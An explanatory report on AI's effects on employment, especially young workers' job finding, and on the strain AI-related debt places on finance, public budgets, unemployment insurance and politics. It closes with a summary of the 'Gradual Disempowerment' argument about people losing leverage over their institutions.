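If 1.5% of employed workers lose their jobs each month (s) and 30% of unemployed workers find one (f), unemployment settles at about 4.8%. If f falls to 24% and s stays the same, unemployment settles at about 5.9%, and the average search, which lasts 1/f months, lengthens from 3.3 months to 4.2. With f still at 30%, s would have to rise by a quarter, to about 1.9%, to raise unemployment by the same amount.

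Unemployment adjusts quickly. Each month it closes a share s + f of the remaining gap to its new level, about a quarter here, so nearly 60% of the rise happens within three months.

The formula leaves out people who are neither working nor looking for work, which is a serious gap when studying young people. Many students go straight from university into a job and never count as unemployed. If employers stop hiring them, some stay in education or put off looking for work. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, found that young people's employment in exposed occupations fell mostly because fewer of them moved directly from outside the workforce into a job. Layoffs played little part.

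The fall was small in national terms. Dallas Fed figures show that the share of employed 20- to 24-year-olds working in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. This age group makes up only about 9% of the labour force, so even if the entire decline had turned into unemployment, the national unemployment rate would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

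### Longer job searches

Two regional Federal Reserve banks have measured these flows, and both found that the change came from the job-finding rate, f. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Cleveland Fed study published on 9 November, shows that unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in those occupations took longer to find new jobs, but they did not leave or lose their jobs faster than before.

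*Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, Richmond Fed, 2026) attributes almost all of the recent rise in American unemployment to people leaving unemployment more slowly. Job-finding rates fell most for workers with stable employment histories in occupations highly exposed to AI. These workers normally find new jobs quickly.

That group is too small to explain the national change by itself. In a follow-up paper, *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) calculated that less-exposed workers account for roughly half of the decline in job finding since mid-2023. Even if AI caused the whole decline among exposed workers, which nobody has shown, the other half would still be unexplained. AI could have contributed to that half only indirectly, for example if programmers who couldn't find programming jobs competed for other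 work.

Canada shows a similar pattern. Lorica cites Bank of Canada research showing that the gap in job-finding rates between highly exposed and unexposed work widened sharply, while separation rates stayed roughly equal.

Older workers may suffer more than young people after losing a job. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs analysis in which people displaced from AI-exposed jobs took about five weeks longer to find work, with the largest effect on workers aged 35 and over. This is compatible with weak youth hiring. Experienced workers may be less likely to lose work to AI but more harmed when they do, since their pay and skills are often tied to one occupation.

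### The payroll study

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of those firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They used GPT-4's ratings of each occupation's tasks to rank occupations by AI exposure, then split them into five groups.

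Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups it grew by about 10%. The headline figure compares the two:

shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

Employment of young people in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their peers' employment. If demand for software or accounting had simply collapsed, older workers in the same occupations should have suffered too, but they show no comparable gap.

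A general hiring slowdown could also explain the age difference, because it hurts people who don't yet have a job most. Graduates enter exposed occupations later than other people enter theirs, so the slowdown would hit young workers in exposed occupations hardest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that a similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where this timing difference is smaller. They also found that departures from exposed jobs fell at least as much as departures from other jobs, so the gap opened because of hiring.

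Their best evidence that AI is the cause comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether people using Claude for a given task mostly hand it over or mostly work on it alongside the model. For each standard deviation increase in hand-over use in an occupation, young workers' employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower, and the effect shrank with age. Working alongside Claude had no such association for young workers, and for workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with growth about 2.4 points higher. A rise in interest rates wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

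The study's published figures of 13%, 16% and 19% mix two measures, so they don't form a single trend. The first two come from regressions that adjust for shocks to each firm, while the 19% is the simple comparison above. By the simple measure, the shortfall widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The firm-adjusted estimates still point the same way, but *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) acknowledges that they have become more sensitive to modelling choices since the researchers improved their data processing. This sensitivity weakens the case, because the adjustment guards against the possibility that exposed young people happened to work for firms that ran into trouble.

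Similar patterns have appeared abroad. According to Lorica, most of the fall in South Korean youth employment since 2022 occurred in highly exposed industries, many of which employed more people in their fifties. Indian IT firms are much more likely to report a fall in entry-level hiring than in senior hiring.

### Why graduates' unemployment has not jumped

If employers are keeping young people out of office jobs, unemployment among new graduates should rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this with the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education, focusing on June, July and August 2026. Graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than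 in the rest of the year, so a comparison with the previous spring would have wrongly suggested that their job prospects had worsened.

They found no significant rise compared with the four previous summers. They also found no significant increase relative to either older graduates or young people without a degree, using difference-in-differences. Suppose unemployment rose from 7% to 8% among recent graduates and from 2% to 2.5% among older ones. They would subtract the second rise from the first and attribute only the remaining half point to something particular to recent graduates.

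Official unemployment counts only people who have recently looked for work, so Fairlie and Wu added graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026.

These results don't rule out a modest rise, because the survey reaches few recent graduates in any one month. Fairlie and Wu's comparisons with older graduates could also hide part of AI's effect if AI makes it harder for older graduates to find work too, as the Goldman Sachs figures suggest.

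Even so, most of the apparent conflict with the payroll study arises because the two studies count different things. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now manages a shop is missing from the exposed occupations but isn't unemployed. Judging by the payroll figures, many young people seem to have made similar moves. The two most exposed groups of occupations held about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, so their 11% decline removed about 6% of the age group's jobs. Growth elsewhere added back about 4%, leaving total employment only about 2% lower. Most young workers were still finding jobs, though perhaps not in the careers they had trained for.

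### Jobs measured against a trend

*AI and the US labour market* (Moder and Pommer, 2026), a study for the European Central Bank covering American workers of all ages, found a muted effect on total employment and growing evidence of harm to junior workers in exposed occupations. Between 2019 and 2025, employment fell by more than 4% in occupations where AI was most likely to replace people and grew by 13% where it was least likely, according to Invezz's *ECB study flags limited impact of AI boom on US jobs* (2026). With other factors held equal, the study estimates a gap of around 15 percentage points, according to the workplace news site Allwork.Space.

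Three of those six years came before ChatGPT, so AI chatbots can't have caused the whole gap. Moder and Pommer think the shift between occupations sped up after 2022, which is consistent with an effect of AI, but a study that starts in 2019 also covers the pandemic and the hiring boom that followed.

In November 2026, a report gave a larger number, 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*, Axios). The report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour-market data, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that promotes retraining. RAISE US began with more than $500 million, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

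The 1.5 million is the gap between actual white-collar employment, about 31.9 million, and the 33.4 million projected by continuing the old trend. Overstating annual growth by about two-thirds of a percentage point over seven years would account for the whole gap. The fall in actual jobs is firmer evidence, with white-collar employment down by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. But that count starts soon after a period of unusually heavy hiring, and the report's researchers name that boom and higher interest rates as possible causes of the decline.

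They also examined job advertisements. In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs in the year to June 2026 was between 3% and 8% below its average since 2021. These are relative declines, so if entry-level jobs normally make up 20% of advertisements, a 5% drop takes them to 19%. The share barely changed across the wider economy.

### Why the studies disagree

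Some results depend heavily on the choice of exposure measure. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a research organisation in Washington, compares unemployment across five levels of exposure. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed workers and by 0.94 points among the least exposed, the opposite of what an AI shock should do. EIG's *All Quiet on the AI Front* uses several exposure measures. Only two showed a relative rise in unemployment for the most exposed workers, of 0.2 to 0.3 points. AI models produced the ratings for both, and one is the GPT-4 measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use.

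Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their payroll analysis with five other exposure measures, and each time employment of young workers fell by 10 to 13% in the most exposed group while it grew in the least exposed groups. The studies' results differ more because of age than because of the measure used. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so a large fall among them barely changes an average for all ages.

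Interest rates are the most popular rival explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher borrowing costs discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment growth differed by about 18 percentage points between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed. The difference didn't change when they controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the rate increases affected office work. The timing is stronger evidence against the interest rate explanation, because the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

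Because of the pandemic hiring boom, every result depends on the starting date. The table shows how the comparison between the most and least exposed fifths changes with that date.

| Starting point | Change in young workers' relative employment by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | About −17 points |
| Mid-2020 | About −30 points |
| November 2022 | About −18 points |

Employment in exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to other occupations early in the pandemic, then lost that gain by late 2022. A study that starts at the peak therefore counts the end of the boom as part of the decline. But if overhiring fully explained the decline, it should have stopped when relative employment returned to its old level. Instead, it continued for more than three years.

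Evidence that the decline began early weakens the case that AI caused it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research that found AI-exposed jobs deteriorating before ChatGPT. Some of the change began even earlier. Cleveland Fed economists found that high school graduates had been catching up with college graduates in job finding for many years, but the slow recovery after 2008 hid the trend, according to Conversable Economist's *Are the Entry Level Jobs Drying Up for Young Adults* (2025). Firms also took time to adopt AI. Two-thirds of Texas firms in a May 2026 survey used it, up from 40% two years earlier, Smith (2026) reports in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*. AI is therefore a more plausible cause of the changes in 2025 and 2026 than of those in 2023.

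Adjusting for education changes the payroll estimate the most. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the difference from 18 points to 9. If AI mainly replaces what universities teach, this adjustment removes part of AI's real effect, and 18 is closer to the truth. If graduates have had trouble for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, 9 is closer. These two explanations are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed fifth of occupations. But education can't explain the whole difference, because among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment still fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed.

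Remote work is another possible explanation, since managers may avoid hiring beginners they can't train in person. Lambert and Schindler found that it accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI in online professional profiles and job advertisements, but it accounts for little of the effect in the payroll data. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in summer 2026 was linked to remote work.

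The ADP sample may also overstate the national gap. For 2022 to 2024, it shows a gap of 13 points between the most and least exposed young workers, while the Census Bureau's much broader American Community Survey shows a gap of 2 points, which could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, partly because the bureau changed how it weights its survey. The finding therefore looks sound for the office industries where people expected AI to be adopted first, but much less certain elsewhere.

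Economists at the Dallas Fed have weighed this evidence differently. In January, researchers there saw only a slight effect on overall unemployment. In September, Smith (2026), in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, concluded that AI had reduced demand for positions whose tasks it does more efficiently than people. Both findings can be right, since AI could reduce demand in a few occupations without raising overall unemployment much.

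### What has not appeared

In the payroll sample, total employment rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%. Base pay has diverged far less than employment. Firms may be reluctant to cut salaries, or the records may miss changes in pay because they exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Companies that adopt AI still report few layoffs, and Lorica notes that they retrain staff much more often than they lay them off.

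Long-term unemployment should also rise if workers are displaced lastingly, but it has been stable since August 2025, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026). Graduates remain less likely than others to be out of work for six months or more, though their advantage is shrinking. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* treats that shrinking advantage as a problem whether or not AI is to blame. A government that waited for economists to agree on the cause would be late to help the people affected.

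In Europe, a 2025 survey of about 5,000 companies showed no sign that AI was replacing workers yet, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026). Economists at the European Central Bank compared firms in the survey that use and invest in AI with firms that don't. Because the survey dates from 2025, it provides little evidence about the effects of the agents that firms began to use in 2026.

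### Fewer students, and later fewer experts

Students have reacted faster than most employers. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported by Business Standard that October. Over two years, undergraduate programmes lost 18% of their students and graduate programmes lost 27%. The undergraduate figures imply a fall of about 7% in the first year, so the decline is speeding up. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so students are choosing other subjects rather than giving up on university.

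Enrolment reflects what young people expect of the job market, and they may be wrong. Someone who avoided computer science in 2026 because of that year's job market would have graduated in about 2030. If firms want programmers again by then, they will find too few, and starting salaries will rise. More students will then enrol, and they may graduate into another slump. Economists call this alternation of shortage and surplus a cobweb cycle.

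The fall will also make later employment data harder to interpret. From about 2030, a drop in the number of young programmers could mean that employers want fewer of them or that fewer people trained. Starting pay would help separate these explanations, since a shortage of applicants should push it up.

Losing junior posts affects a profession more slowly than losing students does, because beginners become experts largely by doing the routine work that firms now give to AI. Suppose a profession recruits 1,000 juniors a year. Half reach senior level after ten years and work for another 25, so the profession has 12,500 senior members. Firms then cut recruitment by a fifth in 2025. The number of seniors stays the same until 2035, when 500 retire each year but only 400 replace them.

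If firms notice at once and restore recruitment in 2035, the new juniors won't be senior until 2045. By then the profession will have lost 1,000 experts, or 8% of the total. For the first ten years, the firms that cut recruitment would have looked more efficient than those that kept training people.

No single firm has much reason to prevent this. A firm that pays to train a junior may lose them to a rival, so each firm would prefer to hire experts trained elsewhere. Some employers are trying to shorten the apprenticeship instead. According to Lorica, the accounting firm EY is experimenting with longer residencies that move beginners more quickly to real projects and judgment calls. If that works, the apprenticeship in the example might take six years instead of ten, and firms could correct a mistake sooner.

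The size of the shortage will also depend on what AI can do by the 2030s. The profession may need far fewer than 12,500 experts if models learn to match the judgment of senior staff. If models remain good at routine work but poor at judgment, firms will need experienced people to supervise much more AI output, after a decade of training too few of them.

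## Which financial, public-budget and political systems could fail next?

Finance is already under more strain from AI than the labour market is. AI companies and their suppliers have borrowed heavily against revenue that may not arrive, and lenders can reduce lending within days. Public budgets and unemployment insurance show no comparable damage, because they depend mainly on wages and layoffs. Voters who want AI to slow down are putting pressure on political systems. A more gradual danger is that governments that need fewer workers will have less reason to serve them.

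### How AI companies and their lenders depend on one another

Money for AI computing passes along a chain of companies. Anthropic's customers pay to use its models, and Anthropic rents computing from cloud providers such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The cloud providers buy chips from Nvidia and others, and either build data centres or rent them from specialists. Lenders finance much of the construction and expect to be repaid from the rent.

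Some suppliers also invest in the AI companies that buy from them. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, and Nvidia invests in companies that use its chips. If a chipmaker puts $10 billion into an AI company that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales although no outside customer has paid anything. If the AI company never attracts customers, the chipmaker loses both its investment and its future sales.

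The companies in the chain have made commitments of very different lengths. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many of these customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic owes much of its computing bill whether or not it uses the capacity.

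*Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the year after 30 September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Four quarters at that level would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than that year's compute payments alone. Kahn reports that in June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted business still to deliver.

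Anthropic has more financial room than these figures suggest. Its revenue is still growing, and it raised a record $81.3 billion in its November IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Of the $895.4 billion in commitments listed in an earlier filing, $213.8 billion was conditional or cancellable (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026). Anthropic also pays only as suppliers deliver the capacity, so it pays later if a data centre is late.

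But suppliers are counting on the money. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion, regardless of how much it uses their cloud services. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the tenth percentile. If that estimate is right, demand still has about a one-in-ten chance of being weaker than the plan allows for.

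### One tenant, many bonds

Trouble at CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, can spread to the lenders who finance data centres. Developers often finance a data centre through a separate company that owns only that building and repays its lenders from one tenant's rent. 董's article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *Coreweave是否会引爆美国垃圾债市场？*, cites Morgan Stanley's count of 20 junk bonds issued under this arrangement, worth $45.6 billion. CoreWeave is the tenant behind seven of them, worth $14.1 billion.

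In late September, investors were already pricing these bonds according to who the tenant was. The seven CoreWeave bonds paid about four percentage points more than safe government debt, while similar bonds with Google's backing paid about two points above it. By mid-October, some of CoreWeave's own bonds yielded more than 16%, a level that usually signals distress.

Credit default swaps give a rough estimate of the danger. A swap works like insurance, in that the buyer pays a yearly price and receives compensation if the borrower defaults. If s is that price as a share of the debt, R is the share lenders would recover after a default, and T is the number of years, then

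probability of default within T years ≈ 1 − e^(−s × T / (1 − R))

In October, five-year protection on CoreWeave cost 11.17% a year. With the usual assumption that lenders recover 40%, the formula gives a 61% chance of default within five years, close to the 63% that 董 reports. According to 东方财富网's *AI债务风险骤升* (2026), the price briefly reached 15.34% on 25 November, which implies a chance of about 72%. These probabilities probably overstate the risk, because sellers of protection also charge for uncertainty and for the difficulty of trading the contracts.

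Oracle, a much larger borrower, could do more damage. Its credit rating is near the bottom of "investment grade", the category many pension funds and insurers must stick to. A downgrade below investment grade would force them to sell its bonds at the same time, whatever they thought of Oracle's prospects.

### If AI disappoints

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn. Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index 17.9% and the broader S&P 500 11.6% (Bomey, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, 2026). On 4 December the Nasdaq fell another 2.4% amid worries about OpenAI's annualised revenue, which had reportedly stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its target (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026).

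The fall isn't a reliable measure of whether the AI industry will earn enough to pay its debts. Nvidia was also dealing with a scandal over its chief executive, an accounting investigation and an export dispute. Its shares fell despite strong earnings and a higher sales forecast. Credit tightened at the same time, and voters made it harder to build data centres.

A financial system has broken when households, firms and governments that could repay a loan can't get one, or when payments stop going through. Falling share prices alone rarely cause this, because shareholders bear the loss and can't demand repayment. Debt is more dangerous because a lender that isn't repaid may be unable to repay its own lenders, who then stop lending to sound borrowers too.

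In its *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026), the Bank of England warns that AI financing has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making stress in one area more likely to spread. The largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all investment-grade corporate borrowing, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

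The Bank also put these companies' debts and other commitments, including leases, purchase agreements and guarantees, at just over $4 trillion (EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026)). This total isn't a forecast of losses, since a company that guarantees a tenant's rent pays nothing as long as the tenant pays. But if AI revenue fell short everywhere, many of these guarantees would come due together, while the guarantors' own income was falling.

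Hedge funds could spread losses on AI shares to other markets. Many invest with borrowed money, and after such losses they may have to sell other assets, including government bonds, to repay it. The Bank of England found that some funds had amplified the autumn's market moves by cutting their borrowing. So far spillovers to other markets have been limited, and Britain's financial system has coped.

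By the test above, finance is strained but not broken. Some AI borrowers face ruinous interest rates, as risky companies can in a working credit market. A more worrying sign would be a sharp rise in borrowing costs for firms with no connection to AI.

### If AI succeeds

Finance could also fail if AI works well. Borrowers rely on their pay to repay mortgages, car loans and student debt. If AI replaces enough office workers, or pushes down their wages, some will stop repaying loans that looked safe when the bank made them.

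Banks hold little capital to absorb such losses. Suppose a bank holds $8 of its own capital for every $100 it has lent to office workers. If a tenth of the loans default and the bank recovers 60% of what those borrowers owe, it loses $4 for every $100 lent, or half its capital. It would then probably lend less to everyone, including people whose jobs were safe.

In an ordinary recession, central banks usually cut interest rates, which makes debts easier to repay. An AI boom could raise them instead. The Bank of England thinks demand for capital to build AI may already be pushing up real interest rates worldwide. Displaced workers could then face lower pay and more expensive mortgages at the same time.

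This has not happened yet. The Bank judges households resilient overall, though some could not withstand much more strain. In the United States, unemployment was 4% in November. Income losses cause defaults in every recession, but there is no evidence that AI has set off such defaults.

AI could also disappoint its investors while still displacing workers. If rivals sell equally capable models for much less, or release them free, customers gain, but the companies with the largest computing bills may never earn enough to pay them. Anthropic warns investors that it might have to cut prices. If AI companies couldn't pay their bills while office workers were losing their jobs, loans to data centres and office workers would go bad at the same time.

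### How displacement reaches public budgets

When someone loses a well-paid job, the government loses tax revenue and may have to pay benefits. Taxes on personal income and payrolls supply more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, and most of the income they tax is wages. Taxes on company profits supply only about a tenth, so a shift from wages to profits may hurt the budget even if the economy grows.

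In this invented example, a worker earns $80,000 a year, on which the government collects 15% in income tax and 15% in payroll tax. The employer replaces the worker with AI that costs $20,000 a year, and keeps the other $60,000 as profit. Unemployment benefit pays 40% of the old wage for six months. The government taxes profits at 21%, but the AI supplier makes none.

| Worker's situation | Wage taxes lost | Benefits paid | Net cost if the government taxes the profit | Net cost if it can't |
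|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed, first year | $24,000 | $16,000 | $27,400 | $40,000 |
| Still unemployed, second year | $24,000 | $0 | $11,400 | $24,000 |
| In a new job paying $50,000 | $9,000 | $0 | $3,600 gain | $9,000 |

The budget improves in the second year only because the worker's benefits have run out. A finance ministry that tracked only its own balance would see a recovery even though the household was worse off.

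The last column could apply if the employer moves the profit abroad or sets it against other losses. It could also apply if competition forces the employer to pass the saving on through lower prices, which helps customers but leaves little profit to tax. Governments would then depend more on taxing what people buy.

A large country could absorb much of this. A million such workers would cost at most $40 billion in the first year, less than 1% of annual federal revenue of roughly $5 trillion. Ten million would cost up to $400 billion, or about 8%, and would raise American unemployment from 4% to nearly 10%. The federal government has borrowed through recessions of that size, but it could usually expect the lost wages to return, which may not happen after lasting displacement.

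### What research finds about AI and tax revenue

Evidence on earlier automation's effect on tax revenue is mixed. *Automation and Taxation*, by the economists Kerstin Hötte, Angelos Theodorakopoulos and Pantelis Koutroumpis, covers 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016. It found that industrial robots reduced tax revenue up to 2007, but found no such effect after 2008. Robots replaced mainly factory workers, so the study is only a loose guide to AI that replaces well-paid office staff, who pay much more tax.

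The US government loses tax revenue when income shifts from wages to software, because it taxes labour more heavily. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that labour faced an effective tax rate of at least 25%, against about 5% for software and equipment. By those figures, a dollar of income that moves from a worker to software yields about a fifth as much tax. The low rate also encourages firms to automate work that people do almost as cheaply.

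In forecasts that assume a gentler change, AI improves the budget instead. In September 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would raise American output by 1.5% by 2035 and cut federal deficits by about $400 billion over ten years. Higher productivity raises revenue if enough of the gain reaches people or companies that pay tax. The projection describes ordinary growth, so it can't rule out losses from mass job displacement.

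In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider the extreme case in which AI replaces most human labour. They suggest that governments could first rely on taxing consumption. But if AI systems later produce most of the economy's output and use much of it themselves, human consumption would also become too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the AI systems directly.

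No published estimate links a fall in tax receipts to current AI models. *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*, from the European think tank CFG, raises the question of whether today's tax systems would survive a surge in productivity combined with falling employment, but does not estimate the lost revenue.

A fall in share prices could hurt some public budgets sooner than job losses do. California taxes capital gains as income and relies heavily on taxes from its richest residents, many of whom receive part of their pay in technology shares. A lasting fall in AI shares would cut the state's revenue even if every worker kept their job. Most American states must balance their budgets, so a state that lost revenue would have to raise taxes or cut services, possibly while more people needed those services.

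A national government that borrows in its own currency has a less definite breaking point. Its budget fails when it can fund the pensions, hospitals and other services it has promised only by borrowing at interest rates that make the shortfall worse. Several governments have less room to borrow than they once did. The Bank of England notes that public debt is rising worldwide relative to output and that government bond yields are near two-decade highs in several rich countries. These pressures come mostly from energy prices, past borrowing and politics, but they would make an AI shock harder to finance.

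### What unemployment insurance covers

Unemployment insurance should show the effects of layoffs before the rest of the budget does. In the United States, each state runs its own scheme and pays for it mainly by taxing employers. States usually tax only the first part of each worker's annual pay, and they charge higher rates to firms whose former workers have claimed more in benefits. The federal government also collects a tax, normally $42 a year per worker, which helps pay for administration and for loans to states.

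Charging firms more when they lay people off discourages layoffs, but it has no effect on a firm that stops hiring. Most of the early evidence of AI's effects on jobs concerns hiring, as the last section explained. A company could therefore use AI to shrink its junior staff for years without paying more towards the scheme.

The scheme also misses many of the people affected. To claim benefits, a worker must normally have earned enough in the previous year or so and lost their job through no fault of their own. New graduates often haven't earned enough. Self-employed people and people who quit usually can't claim either. In 2019, fewer than a third of unemployed Americans received regular state benefits.

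Claims or unemployment can therefore fall while the job market weakens. In November 2026 American payrolls shrank by 6,000, yet the unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4%. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, attributed the fall mostly to people leaving the workforce, according to Xinhua. One month's figures are weak evidence about AI, but a graduate who gives up looking for work would also lower the unemployment rate, without ever having claimed a benefit.

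### What the 2020 surge revealed

In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, new unemployment claims rose within two weeks from under 300,000 a week to about six million. Websites crashed and telephone lines jammed. By June, states were sending only about half of first payments within three weeks. The system failed people who waited months, even though it eventually paid most of them.

States had more trouble processing claims than funding them, because Congress provided extra money. It added $600 a week to benefits, choosing a flat amount partly because many states' old computers couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's wage. It also created a temporary scheme for self-employed people and others who didn't qualify for regular benefits. The scheme covered graduates whose job offers were cancelled because of the pandemic, but not those who hadn't found a job. Looser checks helped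 states pay faster but also made fraud easier. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, estimated that fraud cost between $100 billion and $135 billion.

The surge ended quickly because most employers had closed temporarily and called their workers back. Displacement by AI would probably bring fewer claims each week but keep people out of work longer. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, so the problem would be people running out of benefits before they find work rather than jammed telephone lines.

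A state's reserves would also shrink. Suppose a state has a million insured workers and collects $300 a year for each, $300 million in total. An average claim costs $6,000, so the scheme breaks even at 50,000 claims a year. If claims double from there, it loses $300 million a year, and a reserve of $450 million lasts 18 months. If claims reach five times the break-even level, the reserve lasts four and a half months.

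A state that empties its reserve can keep paying unemployment benefits by borrowing from the federal government, as more than 20 states did during the pandemic. If the state takes too long to repay the loan, its employers' federal tax rises, which increases the cost of each worker when the state most needs firms to hire.

### Political overload

Political systems can fail through overload, when problems arrive faster than governments can make decisions and carry them out. They can also fail if people lose leverage over their governments, which then no longer have strong reasons to respond to them. A loss of leverage might produce hardly any of the noisy disputes that overload produces.

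The clearest signs of pressure are votes on data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 US states in November 2026, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news site Capital B. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and pollution, so the results don't measure fear of faster AI research.

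Polls measure that fear more directly. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In September, Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Expressing concern in a poll requires no sacrifice, though, and people may still vote mainly on prices or healthcare.

Two proposals to Congress for regulating AI differ greatly, and neither is law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A draft that Anthropic circulated, which Politico published in October, would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court of an imminent catastrophic risk.

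Lawmaking can be slow for good reason, because careful debate takes time. But AI is changing quickly, so a bill that takes 18 months to pass could regulate models that companies have already replaced.

The ballots are evidence that politics still works, since voters objected to something and in many places got a binding decision. An overloaded political system breaks when governments can't reach decisions before the harm occurs, or when agencies can't enforce lawmakers' decisions. A useful test would be whether a regulator can hire people able to examine a new model before its developer releases the next one.

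Political pressure also affects finance. A town that blocks a data centre protects its residents from noise and higher bills, but it may leave the developer without the rent it needed to repay its bonds. The Bank of England lists uncertainty over the pace of data-centre development among the causes of volatile share prices.

### The argument about lost leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment*, published in 2025 by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system rebels. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. AI that replaces human work reduces this dependence.

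The argument about states is that automation could make them less dependent on their citizens for revenue and security. A government that relies on taxing wages has an interest in its citizens' education, health and consent. If most revenue came from AI companies instead, it would lose that interest. Rulers have also depended on police and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated security forces would have less to fear from protest.

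Each loss could then make the others harder to reverse. Companies that earn most of the money could spend it on influencing laws and public opinion, and citizens who earn less would find it harder to resist. Competition also discourages companies and countries from keeping people in charge, because they may lose to rivals that don't. Kulveit and colleagues think these losses could be permanent, even if nobody intended them.

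They compare this future with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments need less tax from citizens and are often less accountable to them. The comparison is disputed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, but its institutions were already strong.

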